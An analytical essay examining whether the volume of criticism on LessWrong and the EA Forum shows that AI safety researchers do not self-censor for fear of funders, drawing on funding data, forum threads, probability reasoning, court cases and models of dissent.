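# Whether open disagreement on AI safety forums rules out self-censorship

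## The forums, the funders and the claim

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are public discussion websites that host much of the debate about AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. Members post under their own names, lasting pseudonyms or throwaway "burner" accounts, and readers vote each contribution up or down, giving it a score called karma. Both sites often carry criticism of AI safety organisations, the foundations that fund them and the field's central ideas, and some of it scores very well. Some people infer from this that nobody in the field is holding back for fear of losing money or standing. Judging that inference requires knowing who runs the sites, who funds whom, and exactly what the inference asserts.

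### Two sites and their operators

Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, founded the site, and a team led by Oliver Habryka later revived it, as Habryka recounts in a funding appeal for Lightcone. The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical research. Lightcone also wrote much of the code behind the EA Forum.

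Google Analytics counted about 4.2 million users and 22 million page views on LessWrong in 2025, though visits by AI agents now make such counts unreliable. Far fewer people write there. In November 2025, a busy month, the site had 748 posts, about 212 of them from participants in a single writing residency on Lightcone's campus. Researchers, bloggers, AI company staff and grantmakers all post on the site. When Lightcone asked for donations in 2024, for example, an official of its former main funder assessed the request in the comments.

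The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, so the Forum also covers global poverty and animal welfare. CEA counted 11,419 people who logged in during 2025, up from 11,318 in 2024. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), the Forum's departing head estimated that CEA cut the staff working on it from about five full-time posts to two during 2025, and to a little over one and a half in 2026. She also said, with regret, that drama drives more engagement than anything else on the site and produces the worst comment sections. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety work, has a Forum account that it uses mostly to announce vacancies, publications and calls for proposals.

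The two operators get their money differently. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, used to fund LessWrong directly. The *Lightcone Infrastructure* entry on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reproduces a record of two grants from September 2022, together worth $4.5 million over two years, though the wiki marks the entry as having failed its source check. That support has ended, and private individuals now cover most of Lightcone's needs. Habryka put those needs at about $2 million for 2026 and expected to close the organisation if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* lists $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million, only slightly above the closure threshold, although some gifts reach Lightcone by other routes.

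CEA is closer to the main funder. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), Coefficient is the largest single funder of "meta" charities, which work one step away from direct help, and CEA is one of these. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, CEA's strategy for 2025–26 includes finding a wider range of donors and becoming more independent as an organisation.

Both operators are also involved in grantmaking. CEA has taken over EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds. In July 2026, Lightcone launched *Lightcone Commons*, a grant platform on which outside evaluators advise donors. Anyone who posts a complaint about grantmaking on either site is therefore using a forum run by an organisation that takes part in it.

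### Who pays for AI safety work

AI companies pay for their own staff's safety research. Outside the companies, research groups, training programmes, policy institutes and independent researchers depend heavily on philanthropy, and one grantmaker is far larger than the rest.

Coefficient Giving advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, along with other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its 2025 giving across all causes at more than $1 billion. Over $200 million of that came from other donors, and roughly four fifths of the total came from Good Ventures. Spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants. Coefficient's AI work also includes policy and the training of new people.

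The most useful source on Coefficient's share of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grant platform Manifund keeps up to date. It puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $409 million. The amounts it lists for all funders total about $566 million, so Coefficient accounts for roughly 72 per cent.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How an applicant reaches it |
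|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly the funder's own search; some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No route for AI safety applications |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | The funder's own search; occasional calls, none open |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Mostly the funder's own search |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
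| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Open applications |
| Six smaller funders | about $32M | about $93M | Varies |

*Estimates from Manifund as of 1 November 2026. Some money appears in two rows, because funders give to one another.*

The 72 per cent figure is rough and could be too high or too low. It may be too high because Manifund's total for Coefficient combines two funds, one of which, judging by its name, covers global catastrophic risks in general. It may be too low because Coefficient's public database omits some grants, and an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* said its compiler did not know their total value. Replacing Manifund's total with Coefficient's own 2025 figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, $351 million, gives a share of about 69 per cent. The list also omits some sources,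 such as the fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies in 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* values that fund at over $10 million, which would hardly change the result. A share of about two thirds to three quarters seems a fair estimate for 2025.

Coefficient's share is probably falling. Manifund's expected figures for 2026 put it at about 54 per cent, and even that may be too high, because the $1 billion counted for Coefficient is its allocation for all catastrophic risks. But some of the new money also comes from Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which long relied on the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, took on Moskovitz as a second donor in 2026, and he is paying $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. He is also among the first donors to Lightcone Commons.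 SFF and Lightcone Commons use different people from Coefficient to judge applications (SFF used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026), so a researcher whom Coefficient turns down can get a new assessment there, even though Moskovitz provides part of the money.

### Why criticism might cost something

An organisation with two years of funding has to raise more money before the second year ends, and if one grantmaker supplies most of the money in its field, it has few other places to ask. None of the five largest funders has a general application open to all AI safety work (see the last column of the table). They mostly find recipients through their own research, relying on what they already know and hear about people. A researcher can reasonably suppose that a reputation for being difficult would count against her, and that she would never find out about a grant funders didn't think to offer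 her.

Job applicants face a similar uncertainty. An applicant who wrote a harsh post two years ago and is rejected cannot tell whether the post was a factor. Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people in 2026, and many other employers in the field depend on its grants. People in the field also know one another well. Roughly half of SFF's recommenders have had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone, largely because they are friends with its staff.

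Lightcone's history shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish that a funder has penalised a critic. Habryka, who has criticised Open Philanthropy in public for years, has said that Coefficient appears to keep Lightcone on a blacklist. Eli Rose, who handled the Lightcone grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a different account, in which Good Ventures withdrew from that whole area of giving before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to renew. Rose also said publicly that LessWrong had done a great deal of good. Neither account gives criticism as the reason Lightcone lost its funding, but other grantees may still infer from the sequence of events that criticism is risky.

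Habryka himself has spoken openly about his funders. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a podcast conversation, he called SFF "risk averse and opinionated" while it was one of them. But he is well known and has many small donors, which puts him in a different position from a researcher in the first year of a grant.

Public statements certainly cost one alignment researcher money recently. Manifund reports that on 3 October 2026 SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Nothing in Manifund's account suggests that the statements criticised a funder. The case is evidence only that funders read what grantees say in public and sometimes act on it.

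Coefficient says it wants independent grantees. In its letter for 2025, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors. He may well mean it, but people could still be cautious about what they say.

### Self-censorship and other reasons for silence

Self-censorship is withholding a view one would otherwise state because of the possible consequences of stating it. Suppose a researcher drafts a post arguing that a training programme achieves little, but doesn't publish it because it would hurt the friend who runs the programme. She has censored herself, even though she feared no penalty.

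A chilling effect is self-censorship out of fear of a penalty, whether or not anyone intends or imposes one. If a grantee deletes a paragraph about her funder before a renewal decision for fear of losing her grant, that is a chilling effect, even if the funder would have read the paragraph and renewed the grant anyway.

Preference falsification, a term the economist Timur Kuran coined in 1987, goes further than silence: it means stating a view one does not hold because of social pressure. For example, a job applicant who thinks a foundation's strategy is mistaken might call it sound when a staff member asks him about it over dinner. In Kuran's theory, people differ in how much pressure they will bear before they hide what they think, so a few open dissenters can coexist with many people who privately agree with them but publicly do not. His best-known case is Eastern Europe under communism,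 where dissent could lead to prison. Losing a grant is a far milder threat, and Kuran's theory does not establish how many people a mild threat will silence.

Most of what nobody posts on a forum has duller causes than any of these:

- **Agreement.** Many people think the main funder does a decent job and have no complaint to suppress.
- **Deference.** A junior researcher has doubts about a plan but assumes that the people behind it know something she does not. She gives her own doubt little weight.
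- **Lack of time.** A careful critical post can take days to write, and answering the comments takes more. Someone may drop the idea for that reason alone.
- **Politeness.** A critic may prefer to write to the organisation privately, or to soften the wording. The view has then reached the people it concerns, though the forum shows no trace of it.

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the person would publish if nobody could trace the post and it harmed no one. The person who agrees would still have nothing to write, and the busy one would still lack the time, but the grantee who deleted a paragraph would put it back. The test works less well for politeness, because a critic can soften a point until no reader would recognise it as criticism, and courtesy is then hard to distinguish from self-censorship. Deference causes a different difficulty. Kuran argued that when people conceal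 what they know, others lose the chance to learn it and come to support the prevailing view sincerely. If senior people keep their objections to themselves, a newcomer may sincerely agree with the consensus, partly because she never heard those objections.

### The claim in three versions

The claim is that because people often criticise AI safety organisations, funders and ideas on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and readers reward them for it, people in the field are not withholding criticism for fear of losing money or standing. "Fear" here has to mean fear strong enough to stop someone from expressing a view, since plenty of nervous people publish anyway. Even with that definition, the claim can be read as three different conclusions.

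On one reading, the claim is that nobody in the field withholds criticism for fear of the consequences. A single credible case of someone doing so would refute it.

The claim that fear is rare allows that some people hold back, but only a few, or only seldom. To support it, one would have to compare the number of critical posts people published with a rough estimate of the number they considered but did not write, and the forums show only the published posts.

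*Fear is not general.* Here the claim is only that many people in the field feel able to criticise many targets. That could be true even if most grantees avoid one subject, such as the conduct of the foundation that pays them.

People who argue about this in comment threads seldom say which version of the claim they mean, and they can easily defend the last version and then speak as if they had established the first. People on the other side can make the same mistake. "Some people are afraid to speak", "many are" and "nearly everyone is" also need different evidence, and a handful of anonymous complaints can support only the weakest of these claims.

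## What a large amount of criticism can and cannot show

A large amount of criticism on the forums shows that people are not holding back only if there would be noticeably less criticism when many people were holding back. People who draw the inference seldom state this assumption. It is sometimes true, depending on which subjects people are afraid to discuss and how much they would have written about them without that fear.

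### The quantity nobody can see

The basic difficulty fits in one line:

posted criticism = criticism held × (1 − share withheld)

Readers can count the critical posts that appear on a forum, but not the ones people withheld. Three hundred critical posts in a year might be everything people had to say, or a tenth of the 3,000 they would have written if nothing had held them back. People also drop posts for lack of time or out of politeness, so even if a large share of criticism went unposted, that would not by itself be evidence of fear.

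Trends over time are just as ambiguous. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and criticism of the movement surged in the following months. It is more plausible that people had more to criticise than that they had become braver. If the amount of criticism people hold doubles while the share they withhold rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the number of posts still rises by half.

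Probability theory gives a way to say how much a busy forum should change anyone's mind. An observation counts against a hypothesis only if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the ratio of those two likelihoods sets the size of the change:

odds of chilling after the observation = odds before × (likelihood of the observation with chilling ÷ its likelihood without)

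Evidence that is about equally likely whether or not a claim is true should barely change our opinion of the claim. So the weight we give to "there is a lot of criticism" should depend on how surprising that much criticism would be in a field where fear did suppress some of it.

### An invented example

Suppose a field has 1,000 potential critics. Of these, 800 are dependent, meaning their income or prospects depend on the people or organisations they might criticise, and 200 are independent. Some questions are tolerated, meaning dissent on them brings little or no penalty. Others are risky, meaning people expect a penalty for dissent. Without fear, each person has a 10 per cent chance of posting a criticism on a tolerated question in a given year and a 5 per cent chance on a risky one. Now suppose fear cuts the dependent critics' posts on risky questions by 90 per cent and changes nothing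 else.

| Expected posts in a year | Without fear | With fear |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents, tolerated questions | 80 | 80 |
| Independents, tolerated questions | 20 | 20 |
| Dependents, costly questions | 40 | 4 |
| Independents, costly questions | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 114 |

Here, "a lot of criticism" means at least 100 posts. Without fear, a total that high is almost certain. With fear, it is still about 92 per cent likely if people decide independently of one another. Someone who thought chilling 50 per cent likely before looking at the forum should therefore lower that to about 48 per cent after seeing a lot of criticism. Even if fear stopped dependents from posting on risky questions altogether, the total would reach 100 about 85 per cent of the time, and the same person would end at 46 per cent.

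The change is so small because two thirds of the criticism in the field without fear concerns tolerated questions, which nobody has a reason to avoid. If 130 of the 150 posts had been about risky questions, cutting those by the same 90 per cent would have left 33 posts in all, and a count of 100 would practically rule out self-censorship on that scale. The unstated premise therefore holds only in a field where most criticism is about risky questions.

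A reader could notice the drop from 150 to 114 if she knew that a field of that size normally produces 150 posts when no one is afraid, but nobody has such a baseline for AI safety. A field of 760 potential critics, none of them afraid, would also produce 114 posts.

Who writes the criticism is better evidence of self-censorship than how much of it there is. Independents write 10 of the 50 posts on risky questions (20 per cent) when there is no fear, and 10 of the 14 (71 per cent) when there is. But the risky questions have to be counted separately. Across all the criticism, the independents' share rises only from 20 to 26 per cent, which a reader could easily miss.

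Nobody knows how many posts on costly questions would be normal, so this comparison takes the total of 14 as given. Independents wrote 10 of the 14, a result about 5,500 times as likely with fear as without it. That ratio assumes that dependents and independents hold costly criticisms equally often, which may well be false. Funders tend to back people who share their outlook, and people tend to apply to organisations they admire. If dependents had only a tenth as many objections to their funder as independents did, simply because they agreed with it, they would also write about 4 posts a year even without fear. Authorship can show that something reduces the criticism dependents publish, but other evidence is needed to show that the cause is fear.

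### What the inference does refute

A large amount of criticism is good evidence against sweeping claims of self-censorship. In the example, if fear silenced every dependent critic on every subject, only the independents' 30 posts would remain, and if it silenced everyone, there would be none. A hundred critical posts rule out both. It is wrong to say that people in AI safety dare not criticise the field's organisations or ideas, as a few minutes on either site will show. The volume of criticism also gives reasonable support to the most modest conclusion, that fear is not general.

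The argument is stronger if it rests on reading the posts and sorting them by subject. Suppose a reader of the invented forum counted only the posts on risky questions and found 30 or more. Without fear, the expected number is 50, so a count that high would be almost certain. With fear, the expected number is 14, and the chance of reaching 30 is less than one in a thousand. A reader who began with a 50 per cent probability of chilling should now put it well below 1 per cent. Signed posts on risky questions by dependents would be even stronger evidence.

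This version of the argument is good, but the reader must decide before counting which questions are risky to discuss. Otherwise, someone who believes self-censorship is happening can claim that any subject people have posted about freely must have been a tolerated one.

### How people have made and disputed the inference

On the forums, this inference usually takes the form of surprise that people hold back criticism. In *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, an EA Forum post from January 2023, a member of the LessWrong team wrote that he repeatedly heard people were reluctant to criticize, often for fear of annoying an important funder, and that this surprised him each time. He thought they overestimated how likely and how severe a penalty was, and underestimated how much their silence harmed everyone else's understanding. But he did not take his own ease in speaking as proof that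 others shared it. He had moved into this work mid-career from the software industry and could go back if every employer and funder in the field turned against him. He suspected that this was partly why the reports surprised him.

A commenter on that post, who had written a critique of longtermism well known among effective altruists, had once attributed such fears to social anxiety. Then an organisation committed to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do, turned her down because she was not convinced of it. She did not resent the organisation, but concluded that the fears were more justified than she had thought. Her case is hard to classify because the organisation gave her opinion as its reason, and nothing in her account suggests that it objected to her voicing that opinion. That distinction may not reassure an applicant who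 shares her doubts and has not yet published them.

In *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, an EA Forum thread of February 2023, one commenter would "roll to disbelieve" that bad consequences for critics were a serious problem. The commenter suspected a cascade instead, in which someone claims that critics suffer, other people post anonymously as a result, and the anonymous posts make the claim look true, so still more people hide their names. Even if the commenter is right, such a cascade would lead people to withhold criticism, because a chilling effect requires only the fear of a penalty. The remedy would be different, though, since funders who were not punishing anyone could not fix the problem by punishing fewer people.

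Other people in the thread gave evidence from their own careers. One was pleasantly surprised by how many people in effective altruism give harsh opinions under their real names, and said that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ignores applicants' Forum history when it hires. Another had criticised eleven organisations, including Open Philanthropy, and guessed that doing so had helped on balance. An academic who runs a blog devoted to criticising effective altruism has given a similar account elsewhere on the Forum. The academic reported regular invitations to speak at the movement's events and readers who work through the longest and most technical posts, but also some frightening moments.

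These reports are credible, and they are evidence against the claim that organisations routinely punish critics. But they all come from people who post, and someone who drafted a criticism and deleted it, or who suffered for one and left the field, is much less likely to comment. Another participant in the burner-account thread complained that all anyone had was "anecdotes and vibes", which seems a fair description of the evidence on both sides.

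An EA Forum essay from early 2023, about which groups find it uncomfortable to criticise which others, discussed whether plentiful criticism shows that people aren't holding back. A reader of the draft had told the author that discomfort was not a problem. The essay also addressed the objection that effective altruism was already receiving "tons of criticism". The author answered that the loud critics are not necessarily the well-informed ones. He knew several people who had given him new and interesting arguments in conversation but were reluctant to post them. He thought those best placed to criticise generally stayed quiet, while public critics tended to have less to lose. He added that a lot of poor or repetitive criticism tires readers, so good criticism may get less attention when there is more criticism overall.

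If his account is accurate, he had seen some of the withheld criticism in the formula. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns criticism that forum readers cannot see, but nobody else can check it, and several acquaintances are a small sample.

Michael Plant, a philosopher who has often criticised parts of effective altruism, commented on the essay that he had frequently heard people say that others feel free to criticise. He thought these people were generalising from themselves. They feel comfortable and see others criticising, so they conclude that everyone is comfortable and that everything important gets said. Plant suspected that people who control money make this error especially easily, because they work mostly with people who agree with them and feel safe enough to push back. People with more serious disagreements may say nothing. The funder then hears regular dissent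 and concludes that people speak freely and broadly agree.

Plant's account explains how a sincere and attentive funder could get this wrong without anyone having made a threat. He said he spoke to many people who did not find longtermism very plausible and had decided that it was unwise to say so. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "many" could be a large share of the field or a tiny one. He also described his own public criticism as difficult and stressful, although he had done a good deal of it and thought others might imagine he enjoyed it. This is useful mainly as a warning that readers cannot tell from a confident signed post how its author felt about publishing it, or how close he came to withholding it.

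### How much one persistent critic proves

American courts face a similar problem when someone sues officials for retaliating against his speech and the officials point out that he kept talking. Robert Bennie, a Nebraska financial adviser and Tea Party activist, had called President Obama a communist in a newspaper. State regulators questioned his employer about him, partly because of his politics, and he continued his political activity. The legal test is whether the officials' conduct would have deterred "a person of ordinary firmness". On appeal in *Bennie v. Munn*, Chief Judge Riley (2016) wrote that Bennie's carrying on "proves little", in part because Bennie did not yet have confirmation of why the regulators were asking questions. The general principle, stated in the earlier trial ruling, is that officials should not escape liability merely because an unusually determined person persists,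 though his behavior may be some evidence of how a reasonable person would have behaved.

The same discount applies to a forum's best-known critics, because the more determined critics become the best known. And just as Bennie didn't know the regulators' motives, a grantee may not know that a funder quietly passed her over because of a post, so she may go on posting.

But Bennie lost, because the trial court found that the regulators' conduct would not have silenced an ordinary person. The appeals court upheld that finding, though it accepted that the record might have supported the opposite one. A judge can decline to treat continued speech as proof that speaking was safe and still require more than official disapproval to show that speech was chilled. Readers of the forums would do well to be equally strict about both inferences.

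### A hypothesis that has to be able to fail

Defenders of the inference have a good answer to much of this. If someone can reconcile every pattern of posting with widespread fear, then no pattern can support her belief that fear is widespread. She might say that people are afraid when the forums are quiet, that critics were afraid to sign when criticism is anonymous, that independents who sign their posts had nothing to lose, and that a grantee who signs one must be exceptionally brave. Any of these explanations may be correct about a particular case, but if she is prepared to give all of them, no pattern of posting could count against her belief.

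The point follows from a rule that Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates with witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, complained in 1631 that the accusers took an evil life as proof of guilt and a virtuous life as proof too, because witches dissemble. Probability theory does not allow this. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the observation:

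P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

Confidence in a claim before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the possible levels of confidence afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one of two possible outcomes would raise confidence, the other must lower it.

The rule holds for the invented forum. Before anyone looks, the chance of fewer than 100 posts is just under 4 per cent, and a count that low would raise the probability of chilling from 50 per cent to nearly 100. The chance of 100 or more posts is just over 96 per cent, and a count that high would lower the probability to 48 per cent. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 50 per cent. So anyone who would have treated a silent forum as strong evidence of chilling must accept a busy one as evidence against it. But it may be only weak evidence, because a small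 drop that was very likely can balance a large rise that was very unlikely. Defenders of the inference go wrong when they treat the small drop as settling the question.

Committing in advance to a test for self-censorship keeps people from judging the evidence by the result they want, a problem that American free-speech law illustrates. According to *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, the Supreme Court has never set out what it takes to prove that a government action unlawfully chills speech. In *Laird v. Tatum*, it turned away people who said that army surveillance had inhibited them, because a "subjective" chill was no substitute for objective harm. Yet in 2021 it struck down a California rule requiring charities to disclose their donors to the state, over a dissent that objected that the challengers had not had to show any actual burden. The article concludes that justices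 invoke chill when it helps the result they want and dismiss it when it does not. People arguing about self-censorship in comment threads are at least as free to do the same.

If fear does suppress criticism on costly questions in AI safety, then several things should be true that a count of posts would not reveal, and any of them could turn out false:

- Dependent critics should write a smaller share of the signed posts on costly questions than of those on tolerated ones. If grantees criticise their own funder as readily as they criticise a stranger's research agenda, that is strong evidence against chilling.
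- People should become more critical once nobody can trace their words to them, or once they have left the job or no longer need the grant. People who simply agreed with their funder would have no reason to change.
- Opinions that people give in a survey they trust should be harsher than the ones they sign, on the same question. If the two match, there is little left for fear to explain.
- When trouble at an organisation becomes public, it should sometimes emerge that people knew earlier and kept quiet because of what speaking might have cost them.
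- As more funders enter the field, grantees should grow bolder about the largest one. Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety money is probably falling already, so this prediction could be checked over the next few years.

None of these predictions would be conclusive alone. A former employee may be more critical because she is bitter, and anonymity attracts people who want to exaggerate. A new funder might bring in grantees who were already bolder. The evidence of self-censorship is strong only if several of the predictions hold on the same questions, and weak if most of them fail.

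Evidence of this sort exists in other settings. FIRE, an American free-speech advocacy group, described a faculty blog at Chicago State University that the administration had targeted. The two professors FIRE names kept posting, and readership rose by 630 per cent from September 2013 into 2015, so by those measures the blog was doing well. But the share of posts that attracted any comments fell from nearly half to 19 per cent. The university's lawyer suggested that people might be bored with the blog. The drop doesn't rule that out, and FIRE, which was arguing against the university, chose its figures accordingly. Still, the comment figures concern less committed participants, whom a chilling effect would reach first.

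People who think fear is rare also need to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. In the burner-account thread, one commenter suggested that people say they fear professional retaliation because it is a more respectable reason for hiding than a fear of funny looks. That is probably true of some of them. But if someone dismisses every report of fear for this reason, attributes every former employee's account to a grudge, and treats every signed post as proof of openness, no evidence could count against their view either.

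## Who signs critical posts

Looking at who signs critical posts can reveal self-censorship that counting the posts would miss. But the reader has to know how much each critic had to lose at the time, and few readers check this.

### The price of a signed post

A person who weighs the consequences will publish a criticism when

benefit of posting > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research organisation called QURI, wrote the 2023 essay about which groups are uncomfortable criticising which others. He asked whether an honest critique of even a very nice manager was worth "the ~3% chance of resentment". He meant the figure as an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual chance.

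Suppose a grantee hopes to receive $200,000 in future grants from a foundation she wants to criticise. If there is a 3 per cent chance that the foundation would resent her post and give her nothing, her expected loss from posting is $6,000. A critic who neither needs nor expects the foundation's money faces the same chance of resentment, but his expected loss is zero. He may therefore post while she stays silent, even if they agree about everything, including how likely the foundation is to take offence.

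Six thousand dollars is small compared with the grant, but it is much more than most people get from writing a post. Good criticism mainly benefits others, such as a funder that corrects a mistake. The author gets some karma and perhaps a reputation for good judgement. The wider benefit should make a grantee who cares about the field more willing to speak, but she will also consider the work she could not do if she lost the grant.

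This kind of selection can be strong without being obvious. Suppose 800 critics who depend on a funder and 200 who don't each have one objection to it, and the benefit they would get from publishing it is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. All the independent critics publish, but the dependent ones publish only if the benefit is above $6,000, which is true for 40 per cent of them, or 320 people. Dependent critics then write 62 per cent of the critical posts. A reader might take that majority as proof that nobody held back, even though 480 dependent critics did.

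Expecting to be ignored can keep critics quiet as effectively as fearing the consequences. One commenter on Gooen's essay thought the trouble in AI safety was that people ignored criticism. The commenter cited some critical posts about deceptive alignment, the worry that an AI system might behave well in training while pursuing other aims. A machine-learning researcher whom the commenter considered very well qualified had written them, but at best one or two comments addressed the argument.

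### A model of who speaks and who trims

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a mathematical model of this decision. They mainly had authoritarian states in mind, but their "authority" can also be an employer or a social media platform. The model works as follows:

- Each person has a level of desired dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and chooses how much to express, a, which can be anything up to δ.
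- The authority has a tolerance, τ, and punishes only dissent above it.
- It notices an act of dissent with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, where ν is its level of surveillance, so stronger dissent is easier to notice.
- In the simplest version, every punishment has the same severity, ψ.
- Each person has a boldness, β, which measures how much she values acting on her views relative to avoiding punishment. Her payoff is β(1 − δ + a), minus any punishment.

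For a signed post that a funder is certain to read, ν equals 1. The writer then has two sensible options. She can say everything she thinks, for a payoff of β − ψ, or trim her criticism to the tolerated level, for a payoff of β(1 − δ + τ). Saying everything is better only when

δ > τ + ψ/β

With a tolerance of 0.3 and a severity of 1, someone with a boldness of 2 speaks her mind if her desired dissent is above 0.8. She also does so if it is below 0.3, because the authority tolerates that much. Between those values, she limits the dissent she expresses to 0.3. Someone with a boldness of 1 would need a desired dissent of 1.3, which is above the scale's maximum, so she never goes beyond what the authority tolerates. An independent critic faces a severity of roughly zero, so he says what he likes.

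In this version, the missing criticism comes from people whose objections are substantial but not strong enough to outweigh the risk. Readers would see many mild posts and a few furious ones, and they could not tell whether a grantee's mild post expressed a mild view or a toned-down version of a harsher one.

The pattern can reverse if the penalty grows with the strength of the criticism and the funder may not notice the criticism. With a boldness of 1, surveillance of 0.5 and the other values as before, people with a desired dissent of up to 0.65 express all of it, while the harshest critics cut theirs to 0.65. Nobody outside the foundations knows how their reactions scale with the strength of criticism, so we can't use the model to work out which posts to look for.

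Daymude and colleagues also show that their results for individuals hold when people act on rough estimates of the authority's policy. In AI safety, a grantee who wrongly believes that her funder is vindictive will therefore hold back as much criticism as one who is right.

The model assumes that the authority wants as little dissent as possible. Of its assumptions, this one fits AI safety least well, because Coefficient Giving says it wants independent grantees. The model is also untested. The Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* reports that the researchers have no data to test it with, because no method can predict what people would have said without an authority. That information is missing for the forums too.

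### Having somewhere else to go

The size of a penalty depends on what else the critic could do. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) distinguished leaving a declining organisation ("exit") from speaking up about its decline ("voice"). Political scientists have since argued about whether people need to be able to leave in order to speak up.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned the idea into a game. A government takes a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave, for a payoff of E, stay and say nothing, for a payoff of 0, or complain, at a cost of c. The government puts a value of L on keeping her. In equilibrium, she complains only if all of these conditions hold:

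- E > 0, so her threat to leave is credible.
- L > 1, so the government would rather give back the benefit than lose her.
- E ≤ 1 − c, so leaving is not so attractive that complaining isn't worth the trouble.

A citizen who stays and says nothing therefore has no good way out, and she may be very dissatisfied. Among grantees, a software engineer who could return to industry has a way out, but a researcher who has spent five years on a subject that only one foundation supports does not. Someone with excellent alternatives may leave without saying anything, for example by taking a job at an AI company, and the forums lose that criticism too. But the game covers only complaints meant to change the target's behaviour, and people also post to inform others or because they like arguing.

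Schoppa objects in *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022) that such models leave out how people organise. He argues that citizens who cannot leave have the strongest reason to act together, whereas an easy exit makes protest less likely. He expects leaders to respond when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, with the worst results in between. In AI safety, his mechanism would show up as a joint, signed complaint by many grantees of one foundation, which would spread the risk and be awkward to punish.

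New funders should make it safer for a grantee to criticise the largest one, but his argument implies that they also make it easier for her to change funders and say nothing. If grantees do not become more outspoken as the field's money comes from more funders, fear is only one possible reason.

### The case for speaking anyway

RobertM, a member of the LessWrong team, was repeatedly surprised in 2023 to hear that people were afraid of annoying a funder. He accepted that critics might face consequences for speaking up, but argued that they should do it anyway.

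RobertM sorted the outcomes by whether someone publishes a criticism, whether it is accurate, and whether the funder then supports the critic's work. The frightening cases are those in which the critic publishes and the funder turns her down. If her criticism was accurate and the funder refused because of it, other people can react only if they can see both the criticism and the refusal. Staying quiet protects an intolerant funder from discovery. If her criticism was wrong, the refusal might be fair, since a bad enough mistake could cast doubt on her judgement. RobertM thought this would rarely happen, and that most well-meaning people who worried about it had imposter syndrome. He wrote that nobody gets better results in the long run by faking beliefs to get money from intolerant funders.

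The argument's weak point is its assumption that people would recognise a punishment when they saw one. The conflicting accounts of why Lightcone lost its funding show how hard that is. A pattern would become visible only after several similar cases, and by then the first few critics would already have been punished. RobertM wanted others to support people who suffered for making rigorous criticisms, but he was not sure what form the support should take. He suggested prizes for early critics who turned out to be right, though a researcher whose grant has just ended would need help sooner.

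Simulations by Daymude and colleagues give him some support. In them, an authority governing 100,000 people adjusted its policy in small steps, keeping any change that left it better off. When the population was bold enough and moderately dissatisfied, the authority almost never found a policy that suppressed dissent, and it came to tolerate nearly all of it. Less bold populations censored themselves almost completely. But this result depends on the authority losing a lot by punishing people, and a foundation with more good applicants than money loses very little by choosing someone else.

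RobertM also followed his own advice by publishing an objection to inviting companies that build AI hardware to career fairs at effective altruism conferences. The disagreement was real, but it seems unlikely that any funder would have held it against him.

### Who is nervous about whom

Gooen's essay is the fullest account of how these downsides differ between groups. It is, as he acknowledged, an informed impression based on his experience as a manager, an employee and a part-time grantmaker, on management books, and on a great many complaints he had heard from others.

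| Possible critics and their targets | What Gooen observed | His explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, of global poverty charities | Criticism seems to be fair game | The charity evaluator GiveWell did not start out as a friend of the charities' leaders |
| Longtermists, of longtermist organisations | Little public evaluation | Evaluators and the people they would judge are social peers |
| AI safety researchers, of strategies and research directions | Many candid discussions, with more still to do | None given |
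| Community members, of funders and leaders | Particular nervousness | There are few funders, and their opinions seem closely correlated |
| Funders, of the groups they could fund | Very little public criticism | Criticising people over whom one has power is even more awkward |

Gooen wrote that upsetting a funder can feel like a lifetime ban from almost every senior position in effective altruism. Although he had worked in grantmaking and knew many of the funders personally, they still made him very nervous. He respected most of them and blamed the situation more than the people.

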